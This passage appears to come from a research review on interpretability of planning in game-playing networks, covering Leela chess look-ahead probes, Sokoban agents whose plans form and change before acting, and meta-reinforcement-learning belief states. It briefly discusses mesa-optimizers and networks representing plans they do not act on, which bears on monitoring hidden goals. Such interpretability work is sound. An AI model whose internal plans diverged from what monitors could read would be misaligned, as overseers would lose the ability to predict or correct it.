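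The important square also changes from the early layers to the late ones. In the example, patching h6 mattered most in the early layers. The rook's later target, h4, became important in the middle layers, and the knight's target, g6, mattered most in the late layers. The effects of h6 and g6 are unsurprising, since the two inputs differ on h6 and Leela computes the knight move's logit partly from g6. The importance of h4 is harder to explain without look-ahead, because no piece moves there on the current turn.

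The target of the opponent's reply did not have a similar effect, even in puzzles where it differs from the target of the first move. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. They suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse.

### An attention head that connects two moves

If Leela uses the rook move to choose the knight move, information has to get from h4 to g6. In a transformer, *attention heads* transfer this information. Each head computes a weight for every ordered pair of squares, 4,096 in total, and the weight determines how much information the first square receives from the second. Leela has 24 heads in each layer.

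When the team patched the output of one attention head at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8 per cent of the puzzles, its largest attention weight was the one that lets the first move's target square take information from the third move's target square. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, setting this weight alone to zero reduced the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5, enough to lower a 50 per cent probability to 18 per cent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

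Jenner and colleagues describe L12H12 as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one. The phrase refers to the order of the moves on the board, since the network processes a single position in one pass. The result is striking for an intervention on one of about 1.5 million attention weights, but it concerns a minority of puzzles, and other routes probably carry the information in many of the rest. In puzzles where the first and second moves have different targets, removing the head's other 4,095 weights did more damage than removing this one, so the head may have a different function there.

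Other heads seem to work out what a future move would achieve. In 78 of them, the weights resemble the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In the example, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except back to d4, where the rook starts. Leela could then still represent the rook's move to h4 but should no longer detect that it gives checkmate from there. Across puzzles whose best line goes past the third move, this kind of block reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

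### Reading the move with a bilinear probe

These experiments show that the third move's target square matters, but not that Leela's activations identify the move. To test this, the team trained a probe with the same structure as the attention weight they had found in L12H12. Writing t₁ and t₃ for the target squares of the first and third moves, and h with a subscript for the 768 activations on a square, the probability that t₃ is square y is

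Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of [ (U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c ]

U and V are tables of learned weights that each turn 768 activations into 32 numbers, and c is a learned constant. In the example, Leela's output gives the first move, so t₁ is g6. The probe applies V to the activations on g6 and U to those on each of the 64 squares. For each square, it then multiplies the two lists of 32 numbers entry by entry and adds up the results to get a score.

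Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lists have two entries instead of 32 and that c is zero. If V turns g6 into (1, 2) and U turns h4 into (1, 2), the score for h4 is 1 + 4 = 5. If U turns d4 into (2, 0), its score is 2. If every other square scores 0, the softmax gives h4 about 68 per cent, and the probe predicts h4. A second probe of the same form then pairs h4 with every square to find where the piece comes from. The right answer is d4, so the full move is rook from d4 to h4.

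A linear probe that predicts a target square from the activations on g6 would need a separate fixed list of weights for each possible target, one for h4, another for h5 and so on. The *bilinear* probe instead multiplies the activations on one square by those on another. With the activations on g6 held fixed, its score for h4 is a linear function of the activations on h4, but the weights of this function depend on the activations on g6 and so change from puzzle to puzzle. The probe therefore learns one relation between two squares, roughly "a move here prepares a move there", and applies it across the whole board.

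The team trained the probe on 70 per cent of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. After layer 12, it correctly predicted the third move's target square 92 per cent of the time. The same kind of probe on an untrained copy of Leela reached 15 per cent, so the probe can't be solving the puzzles by itself from arbitrary features of the board. It could still be working out the move from useful chess features that Leela has learned, such as which squares a rook can reach, without Leela representing the move itself. The interventions make this less likely, since the probe reads the move from the same two squares that they showed to be important. The 92 per cent figure also depends on the selection of puzzles, because there may be no single third move to predict when the opponent has several good replies.

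### Why this is a plan and not an objective

The moves that Jenner and colleagues decoded are steps towards winning. A probe can learn to identify them because they differ from puzzle to puzzle. But Leela learned to match the moves chosen by a search for winning play, and winning is the natural description of its aim in every position, so a probe for the objective would have no contrasting examples to learn from.

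Leela always receives the board from the side of the player whose turn it is, with the pieces marked as that player's own or the opponent's. Positions where White should win therefore look the same to the network as positions where Black should, so comparing them does not provide another contrast, even though the two players have opposite aims.

Leela's chances of winning do vary, and a second output of the network, the *value head*, estimates them. A probe could presumably recover this estimate from the activations, but that would not identify the objective either, because a network trained to lose on purpose would also need to represent who is winning. To vary the objective, an experimenter could compare Leela with such a network, or with one trained on a chess variant that has a different winning condition. None of the chess studies discussed here makes this comparison.

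The team trained the probe to predict the target square of the third move whether or not that move gives checkmate, so its output contains nothing about why the move is worth making. This distinction between a plan and its objective is easy to miss in the example puzzle because the rook's move to h4 ends the game. "Checkmate on h4" could be called the objective of the knight sacrifice, just as "lever four" could be called the goal of an agent looking for the best lever. On the three questions from the first section, the results show that a plan can be decoded from the first input and that the network uses it. The experiments don't measure the objective, and the third question, about adaptation, doesn't apply to a network without memory.

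### Longer lines and alternative lines

Jenner and colleagues studied only the first three moves of a single line. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used the same version of Leela to study longer lines, as well as positions with two good continuations.

Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square. The knight sacrifice belongs to set 112, because the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. In set 123, all three squares are different. L12H12 was the most important head for set 112 but mattered less in the other sets, and no single head had a strong effect in sets 122 and 123. L12H12 also mattered more in positions that lead to checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was more active in those that don't. Leela's look-ahead therefore seems to consist of several mechanisms that apply to different kinds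 of position.

Patching the target square of the fifth move affected Leela's choice of the first move in most of the sets with five moves, though the size of the effect varied widely. For the seventh move, the effect was small and the probe did only slightly better than on an untrained network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is probably near the limit of what Leela can take into account. The claim that it looks "up to seven moves ahead" is correct in this sense, but the evidence is much stronger for the third move than for the seventh. (These counts include the opponent's replies, so the seventh move is the player's fourth.)

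The probes also found the squares of the opponent's moves with high accuracy, but patching those squares had no strong direct effect. Cruz suggests Leela may use this information less directly. The network may also not use it at all.

To test alternative lines, Cruz needed positions where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent, and where each move led to a clear reply and a clear third move. Only about 600 of some four million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the third move's target square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. We would expect this if Leela represents both continuations and the prospects of each affect its choice. The evidence is suggestive but limited, because the effects were smaller than in the main experiments and the published results for individual sets are based on 36 to 111 puzzles.

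Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't determine whether Leela is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. A similar dispute followed the original paper. In the discussion under a critical response, *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, one participant defended the claim that Leela's computation has a particular structure, but said they did not know what it would mean to classify Leela as doing either pattern recognition or reasoning. We don't need to settle this dispute to answer the question of timing, because Leela represents particular future moves before making any of them, and these representations influence its choice.

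### When Leela finds the solution and plays something else

The main experiments used only puzzles that Leela solves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) applies the same methods to puzzles where an earlier layer prefers the correct move but the final output does not. It finds each layer's preferred move with the *logit lens*, which switches off the contributions of all later layers and computes move probabilities from what remains. In one puzzle, the winning rook sacrifice had 88 per cent probability at layer 10 but only 12 per cent in the final output, behind two cautious rook moves.

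Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if the winning move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not at the end. They used filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, and also required Leela to find the rest of the solution after being given the correct first move. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved, so forgotten puzzles are not rare among difficult puzzles of this kind. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68.3 per cent.

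All three lines of evidence for look-ahead reappeared here, where one might expect it to have failed. Patching the third move's target square had an unusually large effect. Removing the single weight in L12H12 reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of the puzzles, as before. The bilinear probe identified the third move's target with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles.

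To find out what overrides the solution, the researchers measured the kinds of move that each layer favours. They used hand-written formulas from an older chess engine, Stockfish 8, that score features of a position such as the safety of the king. For a feature c and a layer's move probabilities π(m), they calculated the average change that the layer's moves would bring about:

preference for c = Σ π(m) · [ c(position after m) − c(current position) ]

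The early and middle layers favoured aggressive moves, while the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the king and reduce the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues call these tendencies *safety priors*, in the sense of safe play. Safe play is sensible in most games but wrong in the rare positions where a sacrifice wins.

They then built a steering vector that makes Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats, and added it at layer 13. They had chosen its strength on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, where it raised the share that Leela solved from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent. On the forgotten puzzles, it recovered the solution in 71.7 per cent of cases. This is good evidence that cautious preferences contribute to the errors, but they may not explain every recovered case. With the same vector, Leela also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in the separate set that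 it had not solved at any layer before, where there was no solution to override. Some of the improvement may therefore come from making Leela more aggressive in puzzles that reward aggression.

A further experiment supports the idea of an override. When the researchers steered Leela at layer 2, the probability of the correct move in the recovered puzzles stayed close to its usual course through the intermediate layers. About three quarters of the gain in log odds appeared only in the final layer. Early steering thus seems to work mainly by weakening the override at the end, rather than by helping Leela find a better solution in the intermediate layers.

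The error probably comes from a habit Leela carried over from other positions. Its training objective doesn't reward caution in these ones. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the forgotten puzzles through the search that generates Leela's training targets, the search put an average of 93.1 per cent of its weight on the correct move. If these positions had occurred in training, Leela would have learned to play the sacrifice.

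### What a decoded plan says about behaviour

These results make it risky to predict an agent's actions from a plan that a probe finds in it. In every forgotten puzzle, Leela's first move differs from the first move of the winning continuation decoded from its activations.

This is partly because the probe needs the target square of the first move. For solved puzzles, that square comes from Leela's own choice, but for forgotten puzzles Sandmann and colleagues had to supply the correct first move. The probe then reads what would follow *if* Leela made the sacrifice, which Leela can represent even when it is not about to make it. This fits Cruz's finding that in positions with two good lines, L12H12 seemed to carry information along each of them separately. The probe is better described as decoding a candidate plan, and something later in the network determines whether Leela acts on it. The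 maze network may work similarly, since its choice between cheese and corner also seems to come late.

Patching the third move's target in a forgotten puzzle lowers the probability of the correct move, so the representation does influence the output. But the network already preferred a different move, and the patch only makes the correct one less likely still. A network can therefore use a representation, which is the second of the three questions, and still act against it. To predict behaviour, a researcher also has to check which candidate is most probable in the final output, in the kinds of situation where the prediction will matter. Testing a probe only on solved puzzles would not reveal that the network's behaviour can differ from what it represents.

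An agent may also represent a plan that it doesn't act on. When Sandmann and colleagues restored Leela's search, it played the winning move in 53.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles when it could examine eight positions, and in 99.1 per cent when it could examine 2,048. The network was the same in both cases, but the search could evaluate the position after the sacrifice, which the value head usually scores as winning.

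## A Sokoban agent: a plan that forms before the first move

Leela computes its plan in a single pass and keeps nothing from one position to the next. Bush and colleagues studied an agent with memory that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Because the agent has memory, they could read its plan repeatedly while the board stayed the same and see the plan change before the agent moved.

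In this version of the game, the agent moves around an 8 × 8 grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. It pushes a box by walking into it, but it can't pull a box or push two at once. A box in a corner can never leave it, so one careless push may make the level unsolvable. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. The agent can see the whole board from the start, so it has to work out the moves but has nothing to find out about its task.

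### The network and its memory

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the design, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in *An investigation of model-free planning*. They wanted a network that might learn to plan without a built-in planning algorithm. A ConvLSTM is a recurrent layer whose memory is a grid, which it updates with small sliding filters like those in the maze network.

The agent of Bush and colleagues has three such layers, and each layer's memory holds 32 activations for every square of the board. At each step of the game, the network runs through all three layers three times before it chooses an action. Each run is called a *tick*. If i(t) is the board at step t after some initial processing, s(t, n) is the memory after tick n, and f is the computation in one tick, then

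s(t, 0) = s(t − 1, 3)

s(t, n) = f( i(t), s(t, n − 1) ) for n = 1, 2, 3

The first line carries the memory over from the previous step. Unlike the agents of Wang and colleagues, the network receives only the board as input, not its past rewards. After 250 million steps of training on 900,000 levels, the agent solved 97.3 per cent of new levels of the same kind.

### Two labels for every square

Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan in this game would consist of facts about individual squares. They defined two labels:

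- *Agent approach direction* is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't do so again in the episode.
- *Box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

Suppose a corridor has five squares in a row, with the agent on square 1, a box on square 2 and a target on square 4. The agent moves right twice, which pushes the box to square 3 and then onto the target. Before the first move, the labels are:

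| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | agent | box | empty | target | empty |
| Agent approach direction | never | from the left | from the left | never | never |
| Box push direction | never | right | right | never | never |

After the first move, both labels for square 2 change to "never", because the agent won't return there.

The labels depend on what the agent does later, so researchers can assign them only after the episode ends. A probe that predicts the labels from earlier activations is therefore predicting the agent's future behaviour. Its predictions across the whole board form a map of the routes that the agent and the boxes will follow. This map is a plan, although it doesn't give the order of the moves.

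The network seems to store its plan as routes on a map rather than as a list of moves, such as left, left, up, at least in a form that a linear probe can read. The team trained probes on a layer's entire memory to predict the agent's action between one and ten steps ahead. Although these probes had 10,240 parameters each, they did only slightly better than probes on the raw board.

### What the probes found

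The main probe takes the 32 activations for one square and predicts one of five classes (the four directions and "never"), so it has 32 × 5 = 160 parameters. A larger version also takes the activations for the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 parameters.

Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be highly accurate by always giving that answer. Bush and colleagues therefore used the *macro F1* score. For a class such as "left", precision is the share of the probe's "left" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the true "left" squares that it finds. The two combine into

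F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and macro F1 is the plain average over the five classes. Always answering "never" would score at most 0.2. The averages below come from the published scores for each class:

| Probe and its input | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| One square, network's memory (layers 1, 2, 3) | 0.80, 0.86, 0.85 | 0.87, 0.93, 0.87 |
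| One square, raw board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Nine squares, network's memory (layers 1, 2, 3) | 0.88, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.94, 0.95, 0.94 |
| Nine squares, raw board | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Adding the neighbouring squares helps the raw-board probe much more than it helps the probe on the network's memory. So the network appears to store most of the information about a square's role in the plan at that square.

The large gap partly reflects a weak baseline. A one-square probe on the raw board receives only the contents of that square, such as a wall or a box, and no information about the nearest target. Beating it shows that the network has brought information to the square from elsewhere on the board. That information could be useful facts about the surroundings rather than a plan, which is one reason the team also needed interventions.

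We also can't learn much about the start of an episode from these scores. The test set contains 25,700 steps from 1,000 episodes, so only about one step in 26 is a first step. The average score over whole episodes could be good even if the network had no plan at the beginning.

### Five steps of standing still

To study the start of an episode, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes. These *thinking steps* gave the network 15 ticks of computation on an unchanged board. They applied the one-square probes after every tick and compared the decoded plan with what the agent then did. The match improved over the 15 ticks for both labels and in all three layers.

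A set of custom levels shows what can change in that time. Each has a corridor with a box and a target at the far end. A second target is at the entrance, and the agent starts next to a box beside it. Pushing this box onto the second target earns an immediate point but blocks the corridor, so the agent can't finish the level. The agent could solve at least half of the levels with the shortest corridor, 2 squares long, without any thinking steps, but it needed three to solve at least half of those with a 14-square corridor.

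In the examples with the longest corridor, the plan after the third tick was to push the box straight onto the target. Over the following ticks, the decoded route grew backward from the far end of the corridor. When it reached the entrance, the plan for the first move changed, and the agent pushed the box out of the way instead.

All 15 readings come from the start of the episode, before any action or feedback, yet they differ. Someone who probed the network only once, after the first tick or even the third, would have found a plan that the agent later dropped without receiving any new evidence. A study of the start of an episode therefore has to specify how much computation the network has done. The reading after three ticks shows the plan behind the first move in normal play, while the reading after 15 shows what the network can work out from the first board with more time.

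The agent's memory changes while it stands still, but not because it is learning from feedback. During this time i(t) stays the same, and the network repeatedly applies the same function f to the same board. The memory after 15 ticks therefore depends only on the first board and the weights, as it does after one tick. An agent that could compute instantly would have the final plan at once. By contrast, the agents of Wang and colleagues could not have worked out which of two pictures earned a point from the first input, however long they computed.

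The probing method may exaggerate the improvement. The team trained the probes on activations from the last tick of each step, throughout the episode. If the network's activations look different in the first few ticks, the probes could miss a plan that was already there. Training a separate probe for each tick would settle this. Such a mismatch probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because in the corridor levels the extra ticks also changed what the agent did.

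The improvement also occurs in a 24-layer network with no recurrence, which the team trained to play the same game. One-square probes of this network became more accurate for box push direction until about the tenth layer, and for agent approach direction until about the sixteenth. The network appears to work out first where the boxes should go and then how the agent should walk, doing in successive layers what the DRC does in successive ticks.

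### An agent that stalls for time

In normal play, nobody holds the agent still, and a wrong first push can make the level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC with three layers and three ticks, and found that it often creates the extra time itself by walking in a small loop without touching a box. It does this although every step lowers its score. They recorded 13,702 of these loops on medium-difficulty levels, most of which began within the first five steps of the episode.

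If the loops give the network time to compute, thinking steps should make them unnecessary. Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of the early loops. The team also replaced individual loops with the same number of thinking steps, and in at least 60 per cent of levels the agent then followed its original path for 30 steps or more. The decoded plans fit this explanation too. At the start of a loop, the probe's score for box directions was 51 per cent, compared with 68 per cent at matched moments outside loops. It then rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60. (The team left the first five steps of each episode out of the probe's training data because the plan was still forming, so the low scores may again be partly the probe's fault.)

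The first move is therefore not always a good boundary between a plan the agent had at the start and one it acquired later. An agent that walks in a circle has moved but learned nothing new about the puzzle. In Sokoban, the first push of a box is a better boundary because it's the first action the agent may be unable to undo.

### How the network builds the plan

A later study of the same network explains why a long route takes several ticks to appear. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan without a probe. Of the 96 channels across the three layers, 59 carry planned movements. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high activation on a square means that a box there will go right.

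The first filters activate these channels on a few squares next to the boxes and targets. Other filters then extend each route by a few squares per tick, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until the two parts meet. Obstacles produce negative activations, which the same filters pass back along a route, so a route that runs into a wall disappears. If two routes leave the same box in different directions, the more strongly activated one suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

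They also tested whether the network relies on what these channels carry over from earlier steps. They set a channel's stored values to zero, so that the network had to recompute them from the current board and the remaining channels. Doing this to the 59 channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. Zeroing a random 37 of the 59, to match the size of the other group, still reduced it by 41.3 per cent. The network therefore carries part of its plan over from earlier steps, which the maze and chess networks could not do.

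### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent uses its plan, Bush and colleagues used the probes' weights as steering vectors, adding the weights for a class, such as "left", to the activations at a square. They designed two types of level, with 200 of each including rotated and reflected copies. In the first, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path. In the second, it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short option. They added the vector for "never" along the short option and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long option.

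| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% (± 32.7) | 29.8% (± 36.8) | 27.8% (± 37.9) |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% (± 13.9) | 30.9% (± 25.8) | 4.1% (± 5.4) |

The random vectors came from five untrained probes and were about as large as the trained ones. Their results vary so much that some of them must have worked quite often, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short path can keep the agent off it. The result for box routes in layer 3 is the most convincing, because the random vectors hardly ever worked there. In layer 1, the trained probes beat the random vectors on box routes by only about 25 points.

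The team repeated the "never" part of the intervention at every step, so the results show that the agent depends on its plan during the episode, but not that its initial plan determines the route. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that their agent usually formed and followed a better plan after they stopped intervening.

In an experiment closer to the start of the episode, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels with a blocked-corridor trap like the one above. The agent solved none of them without thinking steps. It often solved them when the researchers added, in layer 2, the vector for stepping into the corridor at the square of the target by the entrance. They stopped adding the vector as soon as the agent had moved the box near the entrance. Changing the plan in the opening moves thus had much the same effect as giving the agent extra time to think.

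The evidence is less clear on ordinary difficult levels. Taufeeque and colleagues tested their probes on 24,000 cases from these levels, using an intervention that sets the probe's score to a chosen value instead of adding a fixed vector. Changing a box's planned direction had the intended effect in 49.3 per cent of cases, but changing the agent's planned direction did so in only 7.1 per cent. If any of the three alternative directions counted as a success, the rates were 82.5 per cent for boxes and 20.7 per cent for the agent.

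Bush and colleagues found the opposite, that the agent's path was easier to change than a box's route. The networks and methods differ, but the levels probably matter too. According to the 2025 study, the channels for the agent's movement affect its actions only when it isn't pushing a box. In the levels with a short and a long path, the agent can freely choose how to walk. On a difficult level, the plan for the boxes largely determines where the agent has to stand, so a change to its own path may have little effect.

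The 2025 study also compared its channels with the earlier probes. Editing the agent-movement channels succeeded in 53.2 per cent of cases, against 20.7 per cent for the probe. For boxes, the rates were 86.3 and 82.5 per cent. The study argues that the probes gave some weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, so part of each edit changed the wrong channels. An edit using a probe's vector may therefore have a weak effect because the vector is inaccurate, even when the network uses the information.

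### When a wall appears or disappears

In five levels, Bush and colleagues also added a wall after the first step to block the route in the decoded plan. The network replaced the blocked route in all five. In one level, the plan was initially to push the central box straight down to a target. Over the next few steps, it changed to a route that went left, down and then right to the same target.

In five other levels, Bush and colleagues removed a wall, which opened a shorter route. The plan switched to the new route in three levels but stayed the same in the other two, even though the agent could see the opening. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop looking for alternatives.

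The mechanism in the 2025 study offers a more specific explanation. A new wall produces negative activations, which spread back along the old route and remove it. When a wall disappears, the old route stays strongly activated and may suppress a new one before it can form. This is only a conjecture, since it applies findings about one network to another. We also can't estimate how often the agent adjusts its plan from ten designed examples.

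The two failures are still informative about timing, because a plan from an earlier board may survive in the Sokoban agent's memory. If so, the agent could respond differently to the same picture, unlike the maze network. One could test this by starting a new episode from the changed board and seeing whether the agent plans the shorter route. If it does, its plan after the mid-episode change depends on what it had represented before, and an observer who saw only the later steps could mistake a leftover plan for a preference for the longer route.

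The same probes decode the plan before and after each change, so the network seems to encode routes in a similar way at both times. But the probes were trained on activations from throughout the episode, including later steps. A stricter test would train them only on first steps and test them on later ones.

### The plan changes, but what is the objective?

In these examples, the route changes while the apparent objective remains getting boxes onto targets. As with Leela, the probes can't identify the objective because it never varies, so the evidence for it is indirect. Bush and colleagues tested the network on boards with the agent removed, where no action could have any effect. The network still formed routes from boxes to targets, though on some boards the plan vanished again after many steps. They take this as a sign that the network searches for routes that connect boxes to targets.

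If we describe the agent's objective in enough detail to specify which box goes to which target, it can change before the first move. In one level, the decoded plan initially sent two boxes to the same target, the only one the upper box could reach. By the fifth tick, the lower box had a route to a different target. "Push the lower box to the left-hand target" would have been a fair description of one of the agent's objectives after three ticks, but not after five.

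Taufeeque and colleagues make the stronger claim that their network is a *mesa-optimizer*, a term from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues for a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. On their reading, the activation along a route also estimates how good the route is. Unlike the training reward, this estimate includes no penalty for each step. The agent tends to choose short routes only because they connect a box to a target sooner.

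The 2024 paper on the same network was more cautious. It reports a failed attempt to train a probe to find the value of a plan, and concludes, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. The two accounts are compatible if the network compares the strength of routes without predicting the reward for each. But then the activations that supposedly measure a plan's value are the same ones that represent the plan, so an experimenter can't change the value and the plan separately. Every route runs from a box to a target because certain filters, which are part of the weights, start routes at those squares.

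## Agents trained to learn their task within the episode

The Sokoban agent sees its targets from the first step and uses its memory to work out how to reach them. In *meta-reinforcement learning*, the agent needs its memory to find out what the target is. It is trained on many related tasks and then, with its weights frozen, has to identify each new task from its observations and rewards.

Most later work starts from the recurrent agents of Wang and colleagues and of *RL²*, both from 2016. The name RL² refers to one reinforcement learning method producing another. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the first as slow, updating the weights only after several attempts at a task, and the second as fast, taking place in the memory's activations during those attempts. Training maximises the total reward over all the attempts, so the agent can gain by exploring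 on the first and using what it finds on the rest.

Problems in which an agent chooses among levers with unknown reward rates show how well this works. In *RL²*, an agent with 10 levers and 100 pulls earned an average of 83.5 points, compared with 49.9 for pulling at random and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a hand-designed method. (The Gittins index is optimal for an endless series of pulls in which later rewards count for less, so another method can do slightly better over 100 pulls.) With 50 levers and 500 pulls, the agent averaged 438.9 points and the Gittins index 463.7. The same kind of network matched the Gittins index after the researchers trained it to copy that method's choices, so the network was capable of the better strategy but reinforcement learning had not found it.

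### What an agent can know at each step

Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, treat this kind of learning as working out a hidden variable w, the task, which stays fixed throughout the episode. It could be the location of a goal, for example. The probability that the task is w and that the agent has a particular history up to step t is

p(w, history) = p(w) · p(x₀ | w) · Π [ π(aₛ | history to s) · p(rₛ, xₛ₊₁ | xₛ, aₛ, w) ]

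where Π means multiplying over the steps s = 0 to t − 1. The first factor is how often the task occurs, and the second is the probability of the first observation in that task. For each step, π is the probability that the agent chooses the action it did, and the last factor is the probability of the reward and observation that followed.

To get the probability of each task given the history, we divide by the sum of this expression over all tasks. Since the agent can't see w, the same history gives it the same choice probabilities whatever the task is. The π factors are equal for every w, so they cancel, which leaves the belief state:

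bₜ(w) = p(w | history to t) ∝ p(w) · p(x₀ | w) · Π p(rₛ, xₛ₊₁ | xₛ, aₛ, w)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", since the values must be scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. An ideal agent needs to remember only the belief state if its observations show everything else about its situation. Its best action then depends on the history only through the current observation xₜ and the belief bₜ.

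At the start of the episode, the agent has seen only the first observation x₀ and no rewards, so its belief about the task w is b₀(w) ∝ p(w) · p(x₀ | w). If x₀ looks the same in every task, b₀(w) equals the *prior* p(w). The agent can only have learned the prior from how often each task came up in training, so the prior must be stored in the weights.

### Ten cells and one reward

Suppose a reward is in one of ten cells, all equally likely, and the agent has to enter a cell to find out whether the reward is there. Finding cell 1 empty multiplies the probability of cell 1 by 0 and that of every other cell by 1. After rescaling, each of the other nine has a probability of 1/9. The agent's remaining uncertainty, in bits, is

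H = −Σ bₜ(w) · log₂ bₜ(w)

For n equally likely cells this equals log₂ n. The last column below gives the highest accuracy that any probe for the reward's location could reach:

| Moment | Possible cells | Uncertainty | Best probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode start | 10 | 3.32 bits | 10% |
| After four empty cells | 6 | 2.58 bits | 17% |
| After finding the reward | 1 | 0 bits | 100% |

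A probe for the location should therefore be at chance at first, however many thinking steps the agent gets, and accurate later.

Averaging probe accuracy over all episodes would hide how suddenly the agent learns the reward's location. If the agent checks one cell at a time, it finds the reward within four checks in 40 per cent of episodes. After four checks, a perfect probe would score 100 per cent in those episodes and 17 per cent in the rest, or 50 per cent overall. The average rises by 10 points with each check, which looks like gradual learning, although in a typical episode the agent goes from a weak guess to certainty in one step. Researchers can avoid this by grouping episodes by what the agent has already seen.

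Accuracy is also weak evidence of whether the network represents its uncertainty. Humplik and colleagues trained a separate *belief network* to predict the task, using the loss −log b(w), where b(w) is the probability the network gave to the true task. On average, this loss is lowest when the network outputs the correct belief state, even though its training labels contain only the true task. The same is true of a probe trained with this loss. With logarithms to base 2, an ideal probe's average loss would equal the uncertainty in the table (3.32, 2.58 and 0 bits). A higher loss after four empty cells would suggest that the network hasn't retained some of them, or that it stores them in a form the probe can't read.

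### A target that changes and a disposition that doesn't

We can write the ideal agent's rule as π(a | xₜ, bₜ). A specific target, such as cell 7, becomes part of the belief bₜ when the agent finds the reward there. The disposition to search for the reward and return to it is the rule π, which the weights fix before the episode begins. If an experimenter then carries the agent to the far side of the room and it walks back to cell 7, it does so because π makes it return to the reward and bₜ contains the reward's location. As with "the best lever" and "lever four", the agent starts the episode with the goal of getting the reward and acquires the goal of reaching cell 7 during it.

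A probe for the reward's location can find only the agent's specific target, not its general disposition to seek reward. At the start of an episode, the agent's memory is in its reset state and the first observation is always the same, so the activations are identical in every episode. Later the activations differ, but the disposition does not, so a probe still has no examples without it for comparison. A researcher who found the probe at chance and concluded that the agent began without a goal would have overlooked this disposition.

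To study the disposition, researchers need agents that differ in it. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes ways to change training so that agents become sensitive to risk, or act differently when they recognise that they lack knowledge. Suppose one lever always gives 1 point and another gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. An agent that cares only about the average has no reason to prefer either, while one that avoids risk would choose the first, even if both agents hold the same belief about the levers. Comparing their activations could show where the difference lies, but this would be harder than comparing two runs of one network, because separately trained networks may store the same information in different places.

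The prior also makes it harder to say that the agent has no specific target at the start. If training put the reward in cell 3 half the time and divided the rest equally among the other nine cells, the initial uncertainty would be 2.58 bits, the same as for six equally likely cells. A baseline that always guessed cell 3 would be right 50 per cent of the time. If all the cells were equally easy to reach, a good agent would probably head for cell 3 first. This first move resembles the maze network's walk to the corner, but an agent with memory can treat cell 3 as a guess and look elsewhere when it is empty.

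### Is the memory a belief state?

The derivation above shows what information an ideal agent would need, but not what a trained network computes. In *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) tested whether the memory of an RL² agent works as a belief state. They trained a second agent, RL¹, whose memory they erased between attempts at the same task. To compensate, they gave it the task's identity from the second attempt on. They reasoned that if the two agents behaved alike, the RL² agent's memory must hold the same information about the task.

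In one experiment, one of two levers always gave 1 point and the other gave none. Both agents chose at random on the first of ten pulls and correctly on the other nine, for an average of 9.5 points. In the other experiment, the goal was at the left or right end of a corridor, and the agents had two attempts to reach it. Both searched on the first attempt and went straight to the goal on the second.

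Alver and Precup conclude that the memory acts as a belief state. The results are good evidence that the memory carries the task's identity, but weaker evidence that it is a full belief state. One pull is enough to identify the better lever. The first attempt in the corridor ends with the agent at the goal, so no uncertainty remains by the time the researchers erase the second agent's memory. A network that stored only "left lever" would behave the same way as one that kept a set of probabilities. The experiments also compare only behaviour, so they do not show how the memory encodes the task.

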